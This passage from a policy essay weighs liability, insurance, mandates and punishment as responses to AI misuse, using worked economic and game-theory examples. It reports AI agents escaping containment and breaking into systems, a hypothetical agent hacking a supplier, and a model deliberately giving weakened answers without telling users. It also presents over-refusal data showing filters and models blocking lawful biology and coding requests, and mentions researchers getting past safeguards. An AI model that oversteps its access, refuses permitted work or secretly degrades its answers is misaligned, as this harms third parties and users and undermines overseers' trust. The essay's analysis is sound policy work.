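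The leading developers are worth far more than that, but a bigger disaster creates the same problem. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. If we value each life at $10 million, the cost is $10 trillion. Halving a 1% annual chance of such a disaster would be worth $50 billion a year to the public, but only $2.5 billion a year to a developer worth $500 billion.

The threat of prison would not solve this problem even if someone caused the disaster on purpose. A terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen could pay for almost none of the damage, and one who expected to die in the attack would not fear prison.

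### Insurance, near misses and mandates

Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay for the risk in advance. If the law required $10 billion of cover, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $100 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million with it. The developer would then spend $20 million on the safeguard to save $50 million in premiums.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard reduces the risk. An insurer that couldn't tell would charge $100 million with or without it. The developer would then have even less reason to buy the safeguard than it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay for any disaster, leaving the developer's own $1 billion safe.

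Insurers usually set prices from past losses, and no AI system has yet caused a disaster of this size. Weil says regulators would need better ways to estimate the most harm a system could do before deciding how much cover to require. There may not be enough cover available for the largest disasters. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

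Governments can make such risks insurable by limiting what a company owes. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance but caps their liability for an accident. Weil objects that a cap makes sense if the main aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. The example supports him, because if the law capped the developer's liability at $2 billion and required insurance for that amount, the safeguard would reduce the premium by only $10 million, and the developer wouldn't buy it.

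Weil's punitive damages for near misses could also work in this example. Suppose there are ten near misses for every disaster, so the developer has a 10% chance of a near miss each year, and the safeguard halves that chance too. Damages of $900 million per near miss would add $45 million a year to the $5 million the safeguard already saves the developer, so the developer would buy it. With only two near misses per disaster, each award would have to be $4.5 billion to have the same effect, and the developer could not pay it.

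One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. If so, near misses may be too rare for Weil's proposal to work.

Large awards would also give developers a reason to hide near misses. Wijk and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem. They worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and they admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A legislature that adopted near-miss damages would therefore need to require companies to report incidents, and to punish concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves.

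A mandate could require the safeguard however little the developer has to lose, but the government would still have to enforce it. A developer that ignored the mandate would save $20 million a year and add $5 million to its expected losses, for a net gain of $15 million. If inspectors had a one-in-ten chance of catching the violation, the fine would have to exceed $150 million to deter the developer, which is far more than SB 53 allows for a single violation.

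| Policy | Yearly saving to the developer from a $20 million safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $5 million | No | Would need more than $4 billion to lose |
| Compulsory insurance for $10 billion | $50 million | Yes | Insurers can judge the safeguard and provide the cover |
| $900 million in damages per near miss | $50 million | Yes | Near misses are common and come to light |
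| Mandate | $5 million, plus any fines avoided | Yes, if enforced | The regulator chooses a safeguard that works |

The last condition is hard for agents to meet. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Weil goes further and argues that no rules short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability could ensure the safety of frontier AI. A mandate therefore cannot guarantee safety, but a safeguard can still be worth requiring. The safeguard in the example leaves half the risk in place, yet the harm it prevents is more than twice its cost.

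### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of new rules on developers can reply that OpenAI was the responsible user in the Hugging Face case. It launched the agents, chose their task and controlled the computers they ran on. An employer is often liable when an employee injures someone at work, even if the employer forbade the conduct, and a court could similarly hold a company liable for harm caused by agents it runs. California's suit supports this argument because Bonta did not need a new AI statute to bring it.

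This argument is persuasive when a company runs its own agents, but less so when the user is a customer of the developer. For example, a bakery might tell an agent to find cheaper flour, and the agent might break into a supplier's computer to read its price list. The bakery chose a lawful task and cannot inspect or retrain the model. Making the bakery pay might lead it to supervise agents more closely, but the developer could fix the fault for every customer at once. The argument also partly departs from the view that the law should punish only people who misuse AI, since a company would have to answer for harm that nobody there intended.

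Negligence law might also be enough. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it missed the warning signs. A plaintiff would use facts like these to prove carelessness. But Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm other people.

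Negligence law gives a developer with limited assets a somewhat better incentive than strict liability. A developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so in the disaster example the safeguard would save it the whole $10 million of expected loss instead of half. That is still less than the safeguard's $20 million cost. Existing law may therefore be adequate for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face but not for disasters that would bankrupt the company.

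A further objection is that rare catastrophes are a poor basis for rules on ordinary products. The case for the safeguard in the example depends on the 1% annual risk, and below 0.4% the safeguard would cost more than the harm it prevented. We could not learn from experience whether the risk was above or below 0.4%, because the chance of a century without a disaster is 37% at a risk of 1% a year and 67% at 0.4%. A regulator who relied on guesses about such risks could justify almost any burden on almost any product.

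This is a good reason not to require a homework app or a small voice-cloning service to carry billions of dollars of insurance. It is a weaker objection to rules, such as the main duties in SB 53, for the few developers whose systems could plausibly cause a disaster. Those developers can test whether a model helps people make weapons or escapes from its environment, so regulators would have some evidence before the first disaster. The case for requiring a consent check for voice cloning can rest on fraud, which happens often enough for a regulator to measure.

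## What rules on developers cost lawful users, competition and innovation

A consent check that stops a fraudster from cloning a voice also delays everyone who clones one for a good reason. Rules on developers can delay honest customers and reduce their privacy, burden small companies more than large ones, and discourage some useful inventions. But companies also add safeguards voluntarily, so a mandate causes only the burdens beyond those of the safeguards they would have added anyway.

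### Harmless requests that models refuse

A programmer who asks "How to kill a python process" wants to stop a computer program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this question as an example of over-refusal, because a cautious model may react to the word "kill". Researchers measure the problem by giving a model harmless requests and counting the refusals:

Over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests made

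Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured this rate in 21 open-weight models, along with how often each model gave unsafe answers to toxic requests. Five of their results come from OR-Bench, a benchmark whose harmless requests resemble dangerous ones:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Toxic requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
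| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, how often a model refused harmless requests was almost unrelated to how often it gave unsafe answers. Airavata refused the most harmless requests and still gave many unsafe answers, while Qwen did well on both measures. Frequent refusals of harmless requests are therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. But a developer who makes a model stricter may block more harmless requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in some coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

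Newer models rarely refuse harmless prompts in older tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) and Claude Opus 5 (2026), refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a well-known test. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder test that researchers designed to provoke refusals. Ordinary users should meet far fewer refusals than that. In Anthropic's own tests on sensitive topics in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5.

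On a hosted service, a separate filter may block lawful requests in addition to those the model itself refuses. On the hardest OR-Bench prompts, such a filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5 before the model could finish answering, and the model refused another 6.2%. The filter caused nearly three quarters of the over-refusal.

Filters like this affected many more people when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company feared that the model could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it redirected requests on those subjects to a less capable model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, some of which contained requests that Anthropic meant to block. But people who worked in biology lost much more than the average user. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions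 at launch. An update in August cut these redirections by about 85%, so users could ask the model about their laboratory results, but the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic chose most of this caution itself, but it added one filter after the government acted. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then trained a filter that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. If so, the filter inconvenienced lawful programmers and probably prevented little harm.

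A company can make these burdens harder to see. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had Fable 5 sometimes give deliberately weakened answers without telling the user, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, the company apologised for keeping the safeguards invisible. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so making them visible would mean more false positives for a time. Disclosure seems worth the extra false positives, because a user who doesn't know about a restriction cannot appeal or try another product.

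Whether over-refusal outweighs the benefit of a filter depends on how rare and how harmful the misuse is. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 1 million requests, 100 of them harmful. A filter catches 95 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless requests. If each wrongful block costs the user 50 cents in lost time, the total is about $5,000. The filter is then worth having if the harmful requests it catches would have caused an average of more than about $53 of harm each. A filter against voice-cloning fraud could easily meet that test, but one against tasteless jokes probably could not.

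### Identity checks and stored conversations

A company can block fewer harmless requests if it knows who is asking. Anthropic, for example, gives verified life scientists access to models with looser biology filters. The scientists give up some privacy to get a more useful product.

Identity checks, unlike simple filters, create a risk that users' identity documents will be stolen. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that used them to review appeals about users' ages. A law requiring every chatbot user to upload a passport would create many more such collections and exclude people who have no documents.

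Checks can also be impractical. The export controls of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. Legislators could avoid much of this by requiring only the information a safeguard needs. For example, a voice-cloning service has to confirm the speaker's consent but not their nationality.

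Monitoring affects more people than identity checks because it usually covers everyone who uses the service. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The company says the records help detect attacks spread over many requests and reduce false positives. It has promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

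These limits help, but other people can still demand conversations that a company has stored. In 2025, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company over copyright wanted them as evidence. Someone who fears this may not ask a chatbot about an illness or a violent partner, and the harm from unasked questions is hard to measure. A regulator can at least prefer safeguards that store less, such as filters that examine a request and then discard it, though a company looking for patterns of fraud has to keep some history.

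### Compliance costs for small companies

Perault fears that start-ups cannot afford the legal costs, but he gives no figure for them. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that meeting the AI Act's requirements for a "high-risk" system worth €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The study behind those figures estimated that a new quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain.

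A quality-management system is largely a fixed cost, since a company needs one whether it has a hundred customers or a million. Setting one up would cost about 10% to 17% of a year's revenue for a company with annual revenue of €2 million, but less than 0.02% for one with €2 billion. A company that already has such a system would pay much less. These estimates predate the final act and mostly concern products such as hiring software, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of preventing misuse.

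The economists Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang found that compliance work took 1.34% of the average American firm's wage bill from 2002 to 2014. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees, although fixed costs alone would make it highest at the smallest companies. One likely reason is that many laws exempt small companies or require less of them.

A law without such exemptions can do considerable damage. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps on Google's app store before and after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. They estimated that the law led about a third of existing apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. The GDPR applies to companies of almost any size, so the study is better evidence about broad rules than about laws that cover only a few frontier developers. The law also gave people more privacy,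 which a count of apps doesn't measure.

Size thresholds largely answer Perault's objection to laws such as SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up might still be affected if the large developer whose model it rents raises prices or forbids risky uses. Thresholds are less suitable for everyday misuse because small companies can cause much of it. The EU's nudification ban and California's SB 243 therefore cover small companies too. Exempting small voice-cloning services would send fraudsters to the companies least able to stop them. A legislature could instead protect small companies by requiring something cheap, such as a recorded statement of consent, rather than a large compliance programme.

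### Duties an open-weight developer cannot meet

Howell argues that a strict duty to monitor how people use a model and stop any misuse would in effect forbid open releases, because the developer cannot see or switch off other people's copies. She adds that many AI developers build on open-source components they did not make, so they don't fully control what goes into a product or what people do with it afterwards.

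Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, accepts the facts but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that developers of these "unsecured" models should be liable for reasonably foreseeable misuse, like any other developer. In 15 minutes, one of his students installed a version of Meta's Llama 2 without its safety features on a laptop, and it answered a question about making a bomb. Harris could say that Meta chose to publish the weights, so giving up control should not free it from responsibility.

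He is right that the developer controls the decision to publish. A court can reasonably ask whether the developer tested the model first and whether the danger was obvious. That supports duties a developer can complete before release, but not punishing it for failing to recall a file from strangers' computers. The distinction is easy to write into law. The final text of California's SB 1047 applied its shutdown requirement only to copies the developer controlled, which answered part of Howell's objection.

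Harris's proposal would still be expensive for small developers. He wanted a pause on new open releases until developers met certain safety requirements, followed by registration and licensing of higher-risk models. Under one of his suggested criteria, any model that cost more than $100,000 to train would count as higher-risk. Many start-ups and university groups could exceed that. Small companies also often build products on models they can download for free, so a rule that ended open releases would leave them dependent on the few companies that sell access to hosted models.

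### Whether liability discourages invention

A company that has to pay for injuries may abandon a risky product, or it may invent a safer one. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, describe both effects with a simple model of a firm deciding how much effort to put into a new technology:

Research effort = (profit from new − profit from old) + (risk of old − risk of new) × liability cost per injury

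Suppose a new technology would earn 0.2 more than the old one, with liability costs measured on the same scale. If the new technology cuts the probability of injury from 30% to 10%, raising the liability cost of an injury from 0.5 to 1 increases research effort from 0.3 to 0.4. If it instead raises the probability from 10% to 30%, the same change in liability reduces research effort from 0.1 to zero. Liability therefore encourages some inventions and discourages others, and data are needed to determine which effect is larger.

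W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared what large American manufacturers paid for product liability insurance with what they spent on research and development from 1980 to 1984. Higher liability costs went with more research spending when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the average level in the sample, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by an estimated 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which suggests that companies were redesigning products to make them safer.

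The study compares companies, so other differences between them might explain part of the result. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi later acknowledged that "sorting out causality remains difficult" and took a gloomier view of the same evidence. He emphasised that very high liability costs discourage new products and that courts seem to dislike unfamiliar technologies. He also cited an estimate by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that limits on liability led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades.

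AI developers have so far paid little for misuse by their customers, so a modest increase in liability would probably keep them in the range where Viscusi and Moore found that higher liability went with more research. But nobody knows at what level liability would start to reduce AI research. A developer facing its first jury also lacks the decades of accident records that helped machinery makers in the 1980s predict their liability costs.

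The clearest case of liability reducing innovation involves companies that supplied materials to other inventors. In the 1980s, Vitek made jaw implants that broke apart in patients. It went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, while its total revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars. DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind.

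In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) examined 46,645 American medical device patents applied for from 1985 to 1995. They used difference-in-differences to compare implant technologies with other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants to avoid measuring patients' distrust of the failed products. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. After the bankruptcy, each category of implant technology produced an average of 0.56 fewer patents a year than the roughly 1.54 expected if the earlier difference between the groups had continued, a fall of 36%.

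Galasso and Luo also found that American companies' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This supports their explanation that the shortage of materials caused the fall. The suppliers' own patenting on polymers did not decline. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers that took no part in designing or making implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any harm the devices might have caused.

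An AI developer can resemble DuPont, since it may supply one general model to thousands of small companies whose products it barely understands. If it had to pay whenever one of their customers committed a crime, it might refuse to serve security researchers or voice-cloning start-ups. Galasso and Luo's Brookings essay, *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, discusses when it may be better to hold only the maker of the final product liable, such as when suppliers cannot tell safe customers from dangerous ones. For voice cloning, that would mean making the website, rather than the company that trained the underlying speech model, responsible for consent checks.

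The comparison is limited because DuPont lost almost nothing by abandoning implants, while an AI developer might lose important customers. A hosted developer can also watch for misuse and charge risky businesses more, which DuPont could not easily do. But DuPont's costs came from defending lawsuits rather than losing them, so a negligence rule may still frighten suppliers if they need ten years to prove they were careful. Congress could reduce this risk by letting courts dismiss weak cases early.

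Lawsuits against a product's maker seem to do more limited damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced major litigation over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product of that type. The litigation lasted about seven years on average. Applications recovered soon after it ended, other types of device were unaffected, and the companies' patenting did not slow. Devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones.

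This study is the best of the three for predicting what would happen if victims sued an AI company directly, because it follows actual lawsuits against producers. A voice-cloning company that was sued might postpone new features without much effect on the rest of the industry. But a seven-year delay would matter much more in AI than in heart valves. A start-up might not survive it, and the study covered only established firms.

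### The costs of relying on punishment

A government that left developers alone would avoid many of these costs, but victims would lose more. A rule that prevented a tenth of the nearly $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 would save victims about $89 million a year, which is not enough to justify every safeguard. Spread over 100 million lawful users, it comes to 89 cents each, or less than four minutes of their time at $15 an hour. A yearly identity check for every chatbot user could easily cost more than that, whereas a consent check on voice-cloning sites would delay far fewer people. The FBI's total omits unreported losses and most of the harm from sexual images, so the benefit of preventing misuse could be much larger.

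Punishing misuse also costs money. The Federal Bureau of Prisons put the average cost of holding a prisoner at about $44,000 a year in 2023. If David Sanchez serves all 47 months of his sentence for the cloned-voice fraud, imprisoning him will cost taxpayers about $170,000, almost two thirds of the $260,000 he took. They also pay for the investigators, prosecutors and court. Prison may still be worth the money if it stops him from defrauding other people, but a safeguard that prevented the fraud would have saved both the money he took and the cost of imprisoning him.

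Enforcement can also reduce lawful users' privacy. Companies that keep records to help the police identify misusers have to keep them on every customer, because they cannot know in advance who will commit a crime. Courts can limit this intrusion by requiring the police to show good reason before they see a customer's file, a protection that customers don't usually have against a company's own monitoring. But a filter that refuses to undress a woman in a photograph does not need to record who asked, so for that kind of misuse a safeguard may intrude less on privacy than effective prosecution would.

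## How each approach changes the amount developers spend on safety

Rules on developers are worth having only if they lead companies to protect people better. Stricter rules can fail to do this because many AI products pass through at least two companies before reaching a user, and a rule that binds one company can lead another to do less on safety.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can happen with a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. A general developer, G, builds an AI model and makes it safe up to a level *g*. A specialist, D, adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to a final level *f*. In voice cloning, G might train the speech model and D might run the website that sells the clones. Safer products earn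 more, and the two companies share the revenue:

G's payoff = *δ* × *r* × *f* − *a* × *g*²

D's payoff = (1 − *δ*) × *r* × *f* − *b* × (*f* − *g*)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, *δ* is G's share of it, and *a* and *b* determine how much safety work costs each company. The costs are quadratic, so each further unit costs more than the last. The government first announces any minimum safety levels. The companies then agree how to share the revenue, G invests, and D invests after seeing G's investment. If either company abandons the product, both earn nothing.

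Suppose the companies split the revenue equally, *r* is 4, and *a* and *b* are both 1. G's payoff is then 2*f* − *g*² and D's is 2*f* − (*f* − *g*)². Without any rules, D adds safety until a little more would cost as much as the revenue it brings in. Each unit brings D 2 in revenue, so D adds 1. D does this whatever G invests, so G makes the same calculation and also invests 1. Final safety is 2, and each company's payoff is 3.

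Now suppose the government requires D's product to have a safety level of at least 1.6, which is below its current level of 2. G can then stop investing in safety, because D must bring the product up to 1.6 by itself or abandon it. D stays because it still earns 0.64, but it goes no higher than 1.6 because more safety would cost more than it earned. G earns 3.2 instead of 3, and the product's safety falls to 1.6.

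| Minimum safety levels | G invests | D adds | Final safety | G's payoff | D's payoff | Total cost of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.6 for D | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 1 for G, 1.6 for D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 for D | 0.55 | 2.45 | 3 | 5.70 | 0 | 6.30 |
| 2 for G, 4 for D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Under the 1.6 rule, the two companies together spend more than they do without rules but produce a less safe product. Spending is higher because one company does all the safety work, and each additional unit of safety costs it more than the last. A government that judged the rule by total spending would wrongly conclude that the rule had worked.

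Adding a minimum of 1 for G restores safety to 2, because G can no longer leave the work to D. A stricter rule for D alone also raises safety. If D must reach 3, it cannot afford to do so alone, so G contributes about 0.55, just enough to keep D in business. In this example, a minimum for D alone lowers safety only if it is between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, G earns more by investing 1 and selling a safer product. At 2 or above, the law requires at least as much safety as the companies would reach without it.

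Laufer and colleagues prove that, with any costs of this form, some weak minimum for D lowers safety under every revenue split that gives both companies a share. The range of harmful minimums is wider when G keeps more of the revenue. The researchers also found the effect when they solved, by computer, versions in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

### Why companies might want a rule

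The last row of the table shows a rule that makes both companies better off. Each company pays for its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so both invest too little. If each invested 2, safety would be 4 and each would earn 4 instead of 3.

The two companies cannot reach this result just by promising to. Once G has invested 2, D would do better to add only 1, which would give D a payoff of 5 and G a payoff of 2. G foresees this, so it invests less from the start. A law that sets a minimum for both companies makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms call for regulation.

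A contract might achieve the same result without a law. G could license its model only to specialists that agree to meet a stated safety level, and withdraw access from any that fail to meet it. This would work for a requirement that is easy to check, such as whether a website records the speaker's consent, but less well for a vague promise to monitor customers carefully, which a regulator would also find hard to enforce.

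### What the model leaves out

The model applies most directly to a common compromise. Howard and Perault would leave model developers alone but would accept some duties on companies that turn models into products. If those duties are weak, developers could do less safety work because they would know that the companies using their models had to make up the difference. This risk is greatest when either company could do the same safety work. But the developer of a speech model cannot check a speaker's consent on another company's website, so requiring the website to check gives the developer little opportunity to cut back.

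The model is much less informative about prosecuting misusers. D is a lawful business that earns more when its product is safer, whereas a fraudster earns more when safeguards are weak. The threat of prison does not oblige the fraudster to make up for safety work the developer skipped, so the result cannot show that punishing criminals would lead developers to spend less.

Revenue in the simple version comes entirely from safety, which poorly describes an undressing app whose customers pay for the absence of safeguards. The model also leaves out noncompliance, courts and reputations. Courts could correct a weak mandate on the deployer by holding the developer liable. Suppose G had to pay victims 1 for each unit by which final safety fell short of 2. Under the 1.6 rule, investing nothing would then earn G only 2.8, so it would go back to investing 1 and earning 3.

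### Reputation, customers and conscience

When the law punishes only misusers, a developer needs some other reason to prevent misuse, such as avoiding bad publicity. The earlier example left publicity out, so a developer that never pays for harm did not buy a $4 million safeguard that would prevent $30 million of harm. Suppose reports of misuse cost the developer $8 million a year in lost business, and the safeguard would prevent 60% of both the misuse and the lost business. It would save the developer $4.8 million a year, which is enough to justify its $4 million cost without any legal duty.

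Successful prosecution could weaken this motive. If the threat of prison halved the number of misuses, and bad publicity fell in proportion, the safeguard would save the developer only $2.4 million, which would be too little to justify buying it. Misusers would then cause $25 million of harm a year, compared with $20 million if there had been no prosecutions and the developer had bought the safeguard. These figures are hypothetical, and prosecutors are far from deterring half of all AI misuse. Trials might also increase bad publicity by naming the products that defendants used. But a government that relied on reputation to motivate developers could not assume that prosecution would leave their spending on safety unchanged.

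AI companies seem to care about their reputations. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Anthropic told prospective investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The company warned that this could lead to safety incidents, government intervention and reputational harm. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman expected a greater focus on safety to have a cost, but thought the cost was worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

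However, customers do not always reward caution. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. The company warned that the dispute might also lead other customers to delay purchases or buy nothing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). An undressing app would lose its customers if it required the consent of the person in the picture. As Weil points out, the people harmed by misuse are often not customers, so they cannot respond by switching to another product.

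Conscience can matter too, especially where a company depends on employees who could easily find other work. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links OpenAI's more cautious approach in September partly to resignations and to warnings from former researchers. But a company that attracts employees who worry about misuse probably needs less outside pressure than one whose employees don't, and relying on conscience lets the least scrupulous developers do as little about safety as they like.

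### Racing to release first

Even a conscientious company may cut safety work if it expects to lose the market to a faster rival. The hypothetical voice-cloning firms discussed earlier faced a mild version of this problem, since each would lose customers if it alone added a consent check. The pressure is stronger when the first company to finish takes most of the reward.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two companies developing a technology over many rounds. A company that takes precautions pays for them and moves at a speed of 1, while a company that skips them moves at a higher speed, *s*. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, and companies that finish together share it. A company that skips precautions throughout may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

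Suppose the unsafe speed is 1.5, the risk of disaster is 50%, and the prize is worth 100 for each round that a safe race would normally last. If both companies take precautions, each earns an average of 50 per round. If one company skips them while its rival is careful, it wins the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but loses everything half the time, so it earns an average of 75 per round. The table leaves out the cost of precautions and any income earned along the way, assuming both are small compared with the prize.

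| Company's choice | Earnings if the rival takes precautions | Earnings if the rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Take precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Skip precautions | 75 | 37.5 |

A company earns more by skipping precautions whatever its rival does, so both skip them and earn 37.5 each, although each would earn 50 if both were careful. Han and colleagues find that companies competing for a large prize tend to end up in this trap when the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 33% to 78% at a speed of 1.5. At higher risks, companies choose to be careful without outside pressure. At lower risks, both earn more if both skip precautions.

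The model counts only what the companies earn, and a disaster in it hurts only the company that caused it, so that last result does not mean that skipping precautions would be good for society. When a fraudster clones a pensioner's voice, the pensioner's family bears the loss and the developer keeps its place in the race. For everyday misuse, the risk to the company is probably far below the range in which the model's results favor intervention, however much victims lose.

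A common rule can help companies escape the trap. In the example, an expected penalty of more than 25 would keep a company careful if it trusted its rival to obey the rule, and one of more than 37.5 would keep it careful even if it expected its rival to cheat. Prosecuting misusers would not help in this way, because it would not change any of the numbers in the table.

The rule works only if someone detects violations. If a regulator caught one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 375, which is more than the prize and perhaps more than the company could pay.

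In Han and colleagues' model, which has no regulator, a careful company that sees its rival has been careless slows it down in the next round, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. This also slows the careful company. They find that strong enough sanctions can make precautions the winning strategy throughout the range in which the trap occurs, but that badly chosen ones can hold back useful innovation. Rewarding careful companies avoids that problem in their model.

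Each of these sanctions and rewards depends on companies knowing what their rivals have done, which is doubtful in AI development. A competitor can test a released chatbot but cannot easily see how the developer trained the model or which warnings the developer ignored. Even California's attorney general says he learned of most of OpenAI's losses of control only by investigating.

There is direct evidence that companies consider their rivals' safeguards when choosing their own. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on severe risks, to state that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The clause shows why a rule on one developer could affect another's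 safety work, although it does not show that OpenAI has lowered its requirements.

By late 2026 OpenAI was looking for ways to keep rivals at a similar standard. Siddiqui reports that Altman told employees in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors, though agreement could be difficult. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. In a separate policy statement, the company said it will work on voluntary standards with other leading developers "with or without government support". Voluntary standards could help companies that already want to be careful, because they would know what their rivals had promised. But a promise without a penalty doesn't change the numbers in the table, and each company could still gain by breaking it.

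### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

The best evidence on these incentives would be each developer's spending on preventing misuse before and after a change in the law. Developers publish few such figures, so outsiders have to rely on what companies tell investors and on when they release their models.

Anthropic's IPO prospectus treats liability as a business risk. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported that the company said it might face claims from customers and users over harm caused by its agents, and that the legal framework was uncertain. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the company was unsure how well its contracts would protect it. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing, which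 runs to more than 250 pages.

This suggests that Anthropic takes the risk of lawsuits seriously, which it must do for liability to influence its spending, but it doesn't show that the company bought additional safeguards as a result. Companies that sell shares must legally disclose their risks, and investors may sue over any they leave out, so Anthropic's lawyers have good reason to include everything. In addition, the claims Reuters describes would come from customers and users, and most victims of fraud and sexual deepfakes are neither.

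Public warnings could become even less informative. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect companies' lawyers to press executives to tone down their statements about danger, because plaintiffs can use such statements to prove that harm was foreseeable. If so, a company might say less about risk while spending as much or more on reducing it.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after a model escaped from its test environment. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised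 behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

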